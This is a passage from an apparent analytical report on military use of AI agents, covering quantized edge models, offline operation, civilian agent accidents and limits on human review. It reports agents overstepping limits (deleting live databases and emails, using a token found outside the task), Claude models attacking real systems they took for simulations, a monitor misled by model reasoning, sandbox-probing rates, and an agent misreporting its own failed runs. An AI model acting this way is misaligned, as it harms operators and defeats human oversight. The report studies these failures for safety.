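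A briefing may not reveal an agent's unstated assumptions, because the agent may leave them out there too. Questions about specific times and places will expose some of them. Software can catch most breaches of authority by comparing the units in the plan with a list of those the brigade commands. It should also block any action that was not in the approved briefing, since an agent can describe one plan and carry out another. Hepworth and colleagues describe JSwarm, a command language for groups of robots that borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Aboriginal language. An agent could translate its plan into a similarly restricted language to reduce ambiguity, and the commander could approve that version.

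A briefing at 0100 could not reveal that the surrounded battalion would break out at 0300, so the order should give the reason for crossing and name the battalion. The harness could then flag every new report about that battalion and require another briefing before the first vehicle enters the water.

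## Small models running without a network connection

The most capable models run in data centres, so a unit that loses its network connection also loses access to them. Edge models are small enough to run on equipment in the field, so they keep working without a connection, but they are generally less capable. An agent that works offline for hours can also fail in ways that a connected one doesn't, because it can't receive fresh reports and a commander can't question it.

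### Why armed forces want them

An enemy can cut the link to a data centre by jamming it with radio noise or by destroying the data centre. US forces have largely avoided this because their recent opponents in the Middle East couldn't disrupt critical communications. Ukraine's experience of Russian electronic warfare suggests that a more capable enemy would attack cloud systems first, according to Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* (2026).

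The US Army rehearsed these conditions in spring 2026 at Ivy Mass, an exercise in Colorado. Engineers fitted small devices into the communications cables of the 4th Infantry Division's vehicles to imitate jamming. Soldiers had to work out whether a dead link was caused by a broken cable, a hardware fault or an attack, and then switch to backup systems. According to *Emulating the invisible threat* (Feeney, 2026), units sent up hundreds of reports about overcoming interference, compared with two or three in a typical exercise.

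Distance and limited bandwidth cause trouble even without enemy interference. The US Indo-Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii is 9,000 miles from its second-largest data centre, according to Defense One's *How a former Marine is rewriting the future of battlefield AI* (2026). Bala Selvam, chief technical officer of Special Operations Command Pacific, is working with Amazon's cloud business on small computing clusters for battalions. Their design assumed that units would stay connected until a conflict began and that most of the AI would run in the cloud. If so, soldiers would get used to a large model in peacetime and switch to a smaller one just as the fighting started.

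Transmitting can also reveal a unit's position. Two receivers that each measure the direction of a signal can locate the transmitter where the two lines cross. An agent may call its model 15 times during one task, and running the model locally avoids the transmission that each call to a distant model requires.

### What a small model gives up

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers it learned in training. A field computer has room for far fewer of them than a data centre, and a model with fewer parameters generally remembers fewer facts and handles fewer kinds of problem. Developers can fit in more parameters by quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits:

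memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 20 billion parameters takes up 40 GB at 16 bits per weight, 20 GB at 8 bits and 10 GB at 4 bits. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the weights into groups and stores a scale for each group. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of the group's 16 levels. If the levels run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, which brings the 4-bit model to about 11 GB.

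The model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. In an illustrative design with 48 layers, each token (a word or part of one) takes about 0.2 MB, so 100,000 tokens would take about 20 GB, nearly twice the size of the compressed weights. Some designs need much less, but a field computer may still have to limit how much the agent can read at once. The harness then has to summarise the agent's earlier steps more often, which can lose details.

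Speed matters more for agents than for chatbots, because agents read so much. FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, estimate that an agent's task takes about 628,000 tokens of input and 22,000 of output. They also measured how fast OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b runs on different machines. Together, these figures give a rough time per task:

| Hardware | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second | Time for one agent task |
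|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | 10,944 | 262 | 2 minutes |
| MacBook Pro M4 Max | 1,659 | 95 | 10 minutes |
| MacBook Air M3 | 365 | 23 | 45 minutes |

Software that reuses its work between calls would shorten these times, while very long inputs would lengthen them.

Without a network connection, the agent is also limited to data loaded beforehand or collected by the unit. It can't search for anything newer or pass a hard question to a larger model.

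### Measured losses

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared small and large models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for the quality of its decisions and complied with the law of war 92% of the time. Three small models, with three to four billion parameters, scored between 0.17 and 0.22 and complied between 31% and 39% of the time. Compressing them to 4 bits made them worse still, with Llama-3.2-3B's compliance falling from 31% to 7.5%.

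The three AI models that graded the answers were also among those being tested, though biased grading is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A bigger limitation is that the study tested no models between these very small ones and the very large ones, and many edge models fall in that range.

Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested models of 9 to 35 billion parameters on simulated customer service. They ran the same models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and counted how often each agent called a tool it didn't have. Four of the models had these results on telecom tasks:

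| Model | Tasks completed, 16 bits | Tasks completed, 4 bits | Wrong tool calls, 16 bits | Wrong tool calls, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 65.4% | 19.5% | 38.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 54.2% | 50.7% | 19.3% | 23.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 98.2% | 96.3% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 96.3% | 96.9% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Gemma-4-31B completed about as many tasks at 4 bits as at higher precision, but its share of wrong calls doubled. The completion rate didn't reflect this damage because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, which gave the agent time to recover. When only successes with at most two failed calls were counted, the 4-bit version fell 17 points behind. The stricter count is more relevant to an agent that sends orders, because it may get only one try.

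Quantizing Gemma to 4 bits mostly made it repeat its 16-bit mistakes more often. Only 3 of its 1,646 wrong calls at 4 bits named a tool that the 16-bit version had never tried. Jang and colleagues suggest that rounding changes the model's output only where two options were nearly tied. If so, quantization should do little harm to a model that rarely makes a given mistake at 16 bits, as with Qwen-3.6. The wrong-call rate at 4 bits was 1.3 to 2 times the 16-bit rate throughout the conversations, so the damage didn't build up. But these conversations lasted about 16 turns, far fewer than a long planning task would take.

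Quantizing to 4 bits caused significant damage in two of ten combinations of model and task, and quantizing to 8 bits caused none. This is much milder than the collapse in *WARBENCH*, perhaps because quantization damages very small models more. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often models invented the names of software packages. On one set of tasks, quantizing a model with half a billion parameters to 4 bits raised the rate from 54% to 99%.

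Even 8-bit compression isn't always safe. In *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025), an 8-bit agent ran each step faster but retried 3.5 times as often, so it took longer overall. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a small Qwen model recovered from tool failures. Depending on the prompt, the 8-bit version scored from 50 points worse to 35 points better than the 4-bit version. A unit therefore needs to test the exact compressed model it will carry, with the prompts and tools it will use.

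Some of the damage from compression resembles a false completion report. *SteerDistill* (2026) describes a compressed agent that created all the files a user had asked for but left some empty, so a check that the files existed would have passed.

Compression can also make a model's confidence less trustworthy. According to studies summarised in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), 4-bit models are less well calibrated than the originals, especially on questions where the original already had low confidence. Developers can correct some of this miscalibration after compression. However, *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) found that quantisation improved calibration in some models that match images with text.

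### EdgeRunner's claim of parity with GPT-5

FitzGerald and colleagues, who all work at EdgeRunner AI, a company that supplies edge models to US forces, report much better results than *WARBENCH*. They trained gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million records generated from military documents, and claim that the resulting 4-bit model, EdgeRunner 20B, matches or beats GPT-5 on most of their military tests.

| Test | Questions | Who wrote it | Result at low, medium and high reasoning effort |
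|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms | 180 | The company with AI help; three Army officers checked it | Tie, tie, win |
| Combat medic | 446 | The same | Tie, tie, loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | A former Army cyber expert, without AI | Tie, tie, tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | The company with AI help; three Army officers checked it | Loss, win, win |

Seven of the twelve comparisons are ties, which means only that the test found no significant difference. At medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on the cyber questions, but with so few questions the gap could be due to chance. Showing that two models are equal requires a test that rules out any difference large enough to matter. Jang and colleagues used such a test, but FitzGerald and colleagues didn't.

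The company used versions of the same software to generate its training records and most of its test questions. It removed close duplicates, but the model was still trained on similar questions. Outsiders can't judge how similar the questions were, because the company keeps the tests secret, although it invites US military personnel and civil servants to audit them.

Each question asks for knowledge, such as how artillery units respond to enemy fire while under electronic attack. Another language model graded the replies against a reference answer. The tests didn't require either tested model to use a tool, complete a series of steps or report on its own work. FitzGerald and colleagues say the training was meant to add knowledge rather than improve reasoning. Their results suggest that a soldier with a question about doctrine often doesn't need a cloud model, but they provide very little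 evidence about agents.

In April 2026, EdgeRunner released WarClaw, an agent that runs entirely on the user's device and can search databases, interpret intelligence reports and draft briefings. Defense One's *Startup debuts agentic AI assistant for war* (2026) gives no figures for how reliably WarClaw does these tasks.

### The case for edge models

A narrow agent may be more predictable than a general one, because a unit can test it on nearly everything it will do. When Selvam asked senior leaders in the Pacific to list what they expected of everyone, he got only about ten items. A unit can test an agent hundreds of times on each of ten tasks, but not on every question somebody might ask a general assistant. The results also stay valid for longer, since the model on a laptop doesn't change until somebody replaces it.

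Small models can do some tasks very well. At 4 bits, Qwen-3.6-27B needs about 14 GB for its weights and completed 97% of the telecom tasks. But it completed only 54% of the retail tasks, so success at one job is poor evidence that a model will succeed at another. Qwen is a Chinese model, which would probably rule it out for US forces.

A unit without a network connection may have only a paper manual, or no help at all, as an alternative to an edge model. By the same arithmetic as the penalty for wrong guesses, an agent that is right 80% of the time is then worth using if a wrong answer does less than four times as much harm as a right one does good. Repair advice may well meet this condition, because a mechanic can compare it with the manual and see whether the engine starts. Advice on drug doses may not meet it, and EdgeRunner 20B compared least favorably with GPT-5 on the combat medic test.

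### What goes wrong without a link

Even a perfect model would make mistakes without a network connection, because its information would become outdated. An enemy vehicle that averages 10 km/h could be 120 km away after twelve hours, while the map still shows it in the village where it was last reported. The agent also cannot ask anyone outside the unit.

Meanwhile, each headquarters keeps changing its own copy of the plan. Two databases that lose contact can't both accept changes and stay identical. The Marine Corps is evaluating software from a company called Ditto that links nearby radios, phones and drones into a local network. This would keep neighbouring units' copies of the plan the same, but if the whole group is cut off, its plan will still diverge from the brigade's.

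Actions can also wait in a queue until they no longer make sense. In a hypothetical case, a battalion loses its link to its brigade at 18:00 and regains it twelve hours later:

| Time | Battalion | Brigade |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | Its map shows enemy tanks in a village to the north | Has the same map and plan |
| 20:00 | The commander approves a request for artillery to scatter mines on the north road, expecting the tanks at midnight; the message joins the queue | Receives nothing |
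| 23:00 | Its agent proposes moving the reserve company from a farm to a quarry, and the commander agrees | A drone sees the tanks leave towards the east |
| 03:00 | Still expects the tanks | Sends fuel for the reserve company to the farm, and chooses the north road for an ambulance convoy |
| 06:00 | The link returns and the queue empties | Receives an approved request to mine the north road |

The request and the approval are both genuine. If the brigade's agent checks only those and the time of arrival, it may pass the request to the artillery while the ambulances are on the road. Merging the two plans can also produce one that neither headquarters chose. Software that keeps the latest change to each entry will put the reserve company at the quarry and its fuel at the farm.

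The battalion's software should therefore receive the brigade's updates before it sends anything. It can then compare both plans with the version they shared at 18:00 and show officers every entry that either side has changed. The commander should approve each queued action again. The agent also needs to restart from the agreed plan without its old notes, which still put the tanks in the village.

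A slow link makes the order of updates important. If the brigade has 500 MB of updates waiting and the link carries 100 kilobits per second, the transfer will take about 11 hours. Changes to the plan should come first and drone pictures last.

### Rules for working alone

An expiry time would have stopped the request for mines. The commander wanted them for tanks due at midnight, so the software could have cancelled the request at 01:00. For the position of a moving enemy, a simple rule is

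longest useful age = acceptable error in distance ÷ speed.

If the staff need to know where a vehicle is to within 2 km and it moves at 10 km/h, its recorded position expires after 12 minutes. It would be better to show each record's age and a widening circle around the last known position than to delete expired records, because deleting them would soon leave the battalion with an empty map. The system should also block any action that depends on an expired record until an officer confirms it.

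A fallback rule sets out what an agent may do once the link fails. The agent might continue to translate, search manuals and draft plans, but any action that commits another unit would wait until the link returns. The battalion commander could still approve actions within the battalion's own area. The screen should also show whether the edge model or the cloud model is answering, so that soldiers don't trust both equally. Units need to practise with the cloud switched off, but Defense One found it hard to learn whether the Marine Corps had ever done this in its experiments.

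An agent should also be able to abstain, or decline to answer, when it lacks the information it needs, but models don't do this reliably. When Li and colleagues removed 60% of the sentences from their scenarios, even Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 0.84 to 0.52. Models often relied on simple comparisons, such as troop numbers, instead of asking for the missing facts. Compression may make this worse, since it tends to distort a model's confidence most where the model is already unsure. Ordinary software should therefore help decide whether to answer, for example by withholding an answer that relies on expired records.

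Military developers could also remove this ability by accident. EdgeRunner wants its models to stop refusing military requests, and its *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals based on safety or policy from those caused by a lack of information. Training a model to stop refusing on safety or policy grounds could also make it less likely to decline when it lacks information. A unit can check by asking the agent a mix of questions, some answered in its documents and some not, and counting how often it declines each kind.

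## What civilian agent failures predict for military use

Armed forces publish very few measurements of their agents, so most evidence about how agents fail comes from civilian work. Applying that evidence to a headquarters requires an argument, which people often leave unstated:

1. Military agents use the same models as civilian agents, or similar ones.
2. Civilian agents fail because of features that military agents share.
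3. Conditions in a headquarters are no easier than those in a company.
4. Armed forces should therefore expect their agents to fail in similar ways.

A claim that military agents will fail in similar ways to civilian ones could be about the kinds of mistakes they make, how often they make them, or how much harm the mistakes do. Civilian accidents are good evidence about the kinds of mistakes but poor evidence about their frequency. The harm depends mostly on what the agent is allowed to do.

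### The same models in different software

The claim about models is the easiest to check. GenAI.mil offers commercial models, and OpenAI and Google were among the companies that agreed in May 2026 to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Some of the accidents described below involved Claude, which the Pentagon had stopped using by October, but the problem isn't confined to one developer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

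The premise is weaker where armed forces change the model or the software around it. EdgeRunner wants its models to stop refusing military requests. A model compressed to fit on a laptop can make mistakes that the original rarely makes. A military agent also has its own harness, tools and permissions, which can affect its behaviour as much as the model does.

### Three civilian accidents

After Replit's agent deleted a user's live database in July 2025, agents caused similar accidents at Amazon, at a small software company and in a Meta researcher's inbox. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let its Kiro coding agent change a system that customers used to manage their costs. According to The Decoder, four people told the Financial Times that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which interrupted the service for 13 hours. Kiro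 normally needed approval from two people before deploying a change. But Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) reports that it had inherited elevated permissions from its operator, and that a configuration error had widened its access further. An outage is hard to miss inside a company, but the public learned of Kiro's role only in February, when the Financial Times reported it.

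Amazon disputes this account. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, a spokesperson blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". Both explanations could be partly right if someone gave the agent too much access and it then used that access destructively. The cause of a later series of Amazon outages was also unclear. According to Fortune (2026), internal documents first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon says only one of them involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

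PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In late April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. When its credentials did not work, the agent searched the company's code without stopping to ask, found an access token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete a storage volume, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2026). The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live database and its volume-level backups, Tom's Hardware reports.

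*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, gives a 30-hour timeline of the disruption. Some of the company's customers can't operate without the software, so the loss could hardly have gone unnoticed. Railway, which hosted the data, later restored it and extended a policy that delays deletions by 48 hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. The confession in Crane's title is an explanation the agent gave afterward. Like the explanation from Replit's agent, it is weak evidence of motive.

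In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, was trying out an agent called OpenClaw on her email. She told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It deleted more than 200 emails, TechBriefly (2026) reports. Yue saw this happening but couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox before she connected it to her main one. Yue researches the safety of very capable AI, according to Fortune (2026), so inexperience doesn't explain the accident.

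Yue suspects that the main inbox was too large, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. It filled the model's input, so the software compressed the earlier text and presumably lost the instruction to wait. She had also tried to remove every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and thinks she may have missed one.

### Causes that a headquarters might share

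These causes have little to do with cloud computing, car rental or email. All three agents could do more than their tasks required. OpenClaw could delete messages although Yue had asked only for suggestions. A staff agent that works through an officer's account may likewise be able to release messages when the officer wanted only a draft.

The PocketOS agent also ran into an obstacle and removed it instead of reporting it. Failed logins, units that don't answer and downed bridges are routine in war. Training that rewards only finished tasks could encourage an agent to force its way past such obstacles wherever it is later deployed.

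The instruction telling OpenClaw to wait existed only as text in the model's input. If the email software had blocked deletions until Yue pressed a button, her messages would have been safe even if the agent lost the instruction. A military agent that reads thousands of reports will also reach its input limit, and an agent on a field computer will reach it sooner.

People also had trouble stopping the agents. *AI agents are joyriding through production environments* (Wagner, 2026) describes a Palo Alto Networks survey that found companies let agents change live systems but can't trace those agents or stop them quickly. Palo Alto Networks sells security products, so it has an interest in this result. But an intelligence security official has acknowledged a similar difficulty in keeping track of 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil.

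The second premise is therefore well supported, although a headquarters can remove several of these causes. It can give each agent its own account with few permissions, keep access tokens out of files the agent can read, and enforce approvals in software.

### Mistaking a live system for an exercise

Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026 that Claude models had got into real organisations' systems in four incidents during security tests. Each test asked a model to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but did not say which systems were part of the exercise. An outside partner had built the test environment, and a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

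The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real but assumed it was part of the test because it shared the fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated, and took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as evidence of this. It published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped its attack only when it recognised the mistake.

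Nobody noticed the first three incidents when they happened. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and the two affected organisations it could reach at first had not detected anything. People quickly discovered the accidents at Amazon, PocketOS and Meta because something they needed had disappeared. An agent that reads the wrong database or sends a message to the wrong unit may not cause such an obvious loss, so its error could go unnoticed.

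In July, Anthropic said the models had mostly acted on a false belief and the incidents were closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In September, it withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had restarted the models partway through the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 mention possible harm more often but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

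Confusion was therefore only part of the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

Anthropic found no single root cause but suggests that training may contribute. Many training tasks take place in simulations, so a model that is unsure whether its environment is real may be biased towards concluding that it is in a simulation. Other developers also train agents on simulated tasks, so their models could have the same bias.

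Armed forces rehearse with the same staff, software and unit names that they use in operations. Suppose a brigade practises on Monday with an agent that sends orders to simulated battalions, then begins the real operation on Wednesday. If someone leaves Monday's instructions in the agent's input, the agent may treat real battalions as simulated and take risks that nobody would accept with live troops. Real battalions may also receive practice orders if someone leaves Monday's exercise connected to the live network.

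People have made the opposite mistake, taking a simulation for a real event. In November 1979, a training scenario on the computers of the North American air defence command produced warnings of a Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the radars and satellites, which showed no missiles. An agent can make such a check only if its harness connects it to a separate source of information.

Labeling the environment "exercise" or "live" in the instructions is not enough protection, because in all four incidents the instructions were wrong about internet access. The brigade should give exercise agents credentials that live systems reject. Officers should also not let an agent's own account of its situation change what it may do. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it saw only the actions and their results, but only about 1% when it could also read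 the model's reasoning, which led it to classify the environment as simulated.

These incidents are more relevant to cyber operations than to ordinary staff work. In the tests, the models were instructed to attack, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. Anthropic considers similar behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. An agent that schedules fuel deliveries has no instruction to attack, but an agent in a cyber unit might.

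### Measured success on real work

A headquarters needs to know how often agents succeed as well as how they fail. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs developed the Remote Labor Index to measure agents' success on real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation, data analysis and web applications. The Decoder reports that the index's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers and are worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. An agent succeeds only if human evaluators judge its work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes this standard as work that a paying client would accept.

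The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 16% about eight months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model had reached 41.3% by November 2026, or about 99 of the 240 projects, compared with 17.9% for the previous version and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The remaining 58.7% includes competent work that was slightly worse than the professional's as well as unusable files, so it is not a rate of dangerous errors. The 41.3% doesn't mean that agents can do two fifths of freelancers' jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while a real job also involves finding out what needs doing. Staff officers spend much of their time finding that out.

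Epoch AI tests agents on work its employees do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It lists the requirements an employee's work would have to meet and scores an agent by the share it satisfies. Epoch would hand over a task only if the agent scored 100%. In October 2026 the two leading models averaged 65%, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected. Hong found that none of the six models tested in November met the employee standard either.

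The agents could average 65% without completing 65% of the tasks. An agent that meets eight of ten requirements on every task averages 80% but completes none. The Remote Labor Index would give it no credit if the evaluators preferred the human's work. A staff can use a draft that meets eight of ten requirements if it knows which two are missing, but an agent can't send it out as an order.

Epoch also removes tasks that agents can do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The finding that no model met the standard therefore applies only to the remaining tasks and understates how much agents can do.

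In the October test, GPT-6 Astra made a mistake that would be serious in intelligence work. It ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An agent doing intelligence work could similarly report that the enemy had stopped transmitting when the agent's own receiver had failed. Agents also generally did worse on open-ended tasks that required judgement than on clearly defined ones. Epoch's research is closer to intelligence analysis than most benchmarks are, but no enemy is trying to deceive the researcher.

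### Why incident lists can't give a rate

A list of accidents leaves out the tasks that went well, so it can't show how often agents fail. Fifty deleted databases on such a list would mean one deletion per 20,000 tasks if agents had performed a million tasks with access to live databases, but one per 20 million if they had performed a billion. The list may also be skewed by its sources. The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news reports, according to the AI Incident Database (2026), and news coverage favours well-known victims and dramatic quotations, which may be why so many people heard about Yue's inbox.

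The first three incidents in Anthropic's review involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but this rate would be a misleading estimate of the risk in a military headquarters. The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. All six came from environments built by one partner, and four attacked the same company. Because the failures clustered around a few faulty setups, the risk would presumably be much lower in a correct setup and much higher in a faulty one.

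The search also missed some cases. Anthropic found the fourth incident in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as severe. A military command that wants to know how often its agents fail would need to keep comparable logs and search them before an accident.

### Whether newer models settle the matter

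Newer models fail less often in many tests. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In another set of tests, agents could finish coding tasks only by probing or breaking the limits of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

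But newer models aren't always better. Mythos 5 tried to break the limits more often than the older Opus 4.7, which did so in 48% of runs. Anthropic attributes part of the difference to a choice it made in training. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 on impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, but it released another version because its employees found that one more usable. Anthropic now considers this choice a mistake. Military customers who want fast, obliging agents could push developers towards the same choice. In his memorandum, Hegseth also asks for new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to discover that one is worse.

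The better results may also be less reassuring than they look. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its latest model had stopped by itself once it recognised a real target, but when the researchers reran that case, the model usually continued its attack. People also tend to give a better agent more access, as Yue did after weeks of good results, so the number of accidents could stay the same while the error rate falls.

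### Whether military conditions are easier

Armed forces have some advantages over a small software company. Their classified networks are separate from the public internet, they train people to follow procedures, and their doctrine specifies who may approve an order. If military agents also had narrow permissions, most of the civilian accidents described above would be much less likely in a headquarters.

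Procedures don't guarantee this. Amazon required two people to approve changes, but the rule did not stop Kiro. In the Minab case, officials reportedly bypassed warnings that the intelligence on a target was out of date. The scope of military agents' permissions isn't public. Agent Network's agents need to read a wide range of intelligence and operational systems, but the Pentagon has not published a list of what they may change.

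In other respects, an agent's work is harder in a headquarters. Sources may be deceptive, communications links may fail, and the correct answer may not be known for months. Military conditions are therefore probably no easier than civilian ones for intelligence and planning, but this is unproven for routine administration under tight permissions.

Because of secrecy, the short public list of military failures shows little about how many there have been. The public learned of the Chinese ship from four anonymous sources, and Central Command has kept the Minab findings secret. People who expect more trouble in military use often point to this secrecy, but it hides successes as well, so it isn't evidence that failures are common.

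A mistake can do more harm when an enemy can exploit it. Nobody attacked PocketOS during its 30 hours of disruption, but if a brigade lost its supply records for that long, an enemy who found out could attack while the brigade was short of ammunition. Enemies also change their methods, so an agent that did well against last year's tactics may do worse this year.

Many military actions can't be reversed. Railway could restore a deleted database, but nobody can undo a strike or a radio transmission that has revealed a unit's position. Much staff work is easier to correct, since a headquarters can withdraw a draft, cancel a fuel delivery or recall a company that has not met the enemy. For such work, the headquarters could copy Railway's delay and hold an agent's action long enough for somebody to cancel it. Fast-moving operations often leave no time for a delay, so the agent would need stricter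 permissions there.

How far a civilian finding transfers depends largely on whether it concerns a cause, a rate or a consequence:

| Civilian finding | Transfer to military use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may use any access they hold or find | Strong | Military software also grants access through accounts and tokens |
| An instruction can disappear when software compresses a long input | Strong | Military agents run in the same kind of loop, and field computers have less memory |
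| Good results on a small test may not continue in live use | Strong | Operations are larger and messier than most tests |
| Agents claim to have finished work they have not done | Strong for document reviews, weaker for reports from the field | Reviewing a long list of files closely resembles intelligence staff work |
| Models may treat a live system as an exercise | Strong for cyber units, weak for other staffs | The tests told models to attack, with safeguards off |
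| Newer models fail less | Weak | Progress is uneven, and military tasks and permissions differ |
| The best agent succeeds on 41.3% of freelance projects | Weak | The trend shows rapid progress, but the projects are self-contained and include no staff products |
| No model met Epoch's employee standard | Weak | The work resembles analysis, but Epoch sets its own standard and removes tasks that agents can do |
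| The number of accidents in the news | Not at all, as a rate | Nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without an accident |
| Victims recovered their deleted data | Not at all, for strikes | No backup can reverse them |

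## How much agent output a human staff can check

Most of the safeguards described so far end with a person checking something, such as an analyst reading an intercept or an engineer confirming a bridge's load limit. Each check may take only minutes, but the same few people must do them all while agents keep producing more output. Review bandwidth is the amount of agent output those people can check properly in the time they have.

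### A worked example

Suppose a headquarters keeps four reviewers on duty day and night, and each needs 20 minutes to check a staff product properly. Together they can check 12 products an hour. If agents produce 40 an hour, the reviewers can either check 12 properly and leave the other 28 (70%) unread, or spend six minutes on each of the 40.

Suppose also that 2% of the products are seriously wrong and that a full review catches 80% of those errors. All these inputs are illustrative. Agents then produce 960 products a day, of which about 19 are seriously wrong, and

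errors that pass = products × error rate × (1 − share reviewed × share caught).

If the reviewers fully check 30% of the products, about 15 of the 19 errors get through. Checking all of them would take 14 reviewers on duty at once, and about four errors a day would still get through.

Skimming all 40 products catches more errors than fully checking 12 only if a six-minute review finds more than 24% of the errors in a product (0.3 × 0.8). It might for errors visible on the page, such as two different dates for one event, but probably won't if the reviewer has to open an intercept and find the right passage.

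### Reading, checking and redoing the work

A signature that says "reviewed" can stand for very different amounts of work:

| Kind of review | What the reviewer does | Illustrative time | Errors it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads the product from start to finish | 5 minutes | Contradictions, missing parts, claims the reviewer knows are false |
| Checking against sources | Opens the documents behind the main claims | 20 minutes | Invented facts, misread documents, a missing "probably" |
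| Redoing the analysis | Works from the raw material and reaches a conclusion before seeing the agent's | Several hours | Omitted evidence, faulty reasoning, overlooked explanations |

A reviewer who reads a clearly written report without noticing a problem may feel sure of it without having checked its claims. People who don't understand a subject tend to write about it vaguely, so readers learn to take clear, specific prose as a sign that the writer did the work. But a language model's prose is just as clear when it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) note in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors now often appear as plausible but false output rather than as obvious failures.

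Reviewers also need to know the subject. Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, writes in *GenAI.mil* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a chatbot can turn nothing into a "70% product" in seconds, but that spotting what it made up takes a keen understanding of the material. Agents can therefore save junior staff time while making more work for the few experts who can check the results. Software could at least record which sources a reviewer opened, so that a commander can tell whether the reviewer checked a report or only read it.

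### Automation bias

Even a reviewer with enough time may defer to the machine because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025. The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then gave a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer.

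In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. Showing reviewers an agent's test results might therefore help them decide how closely to check its work.

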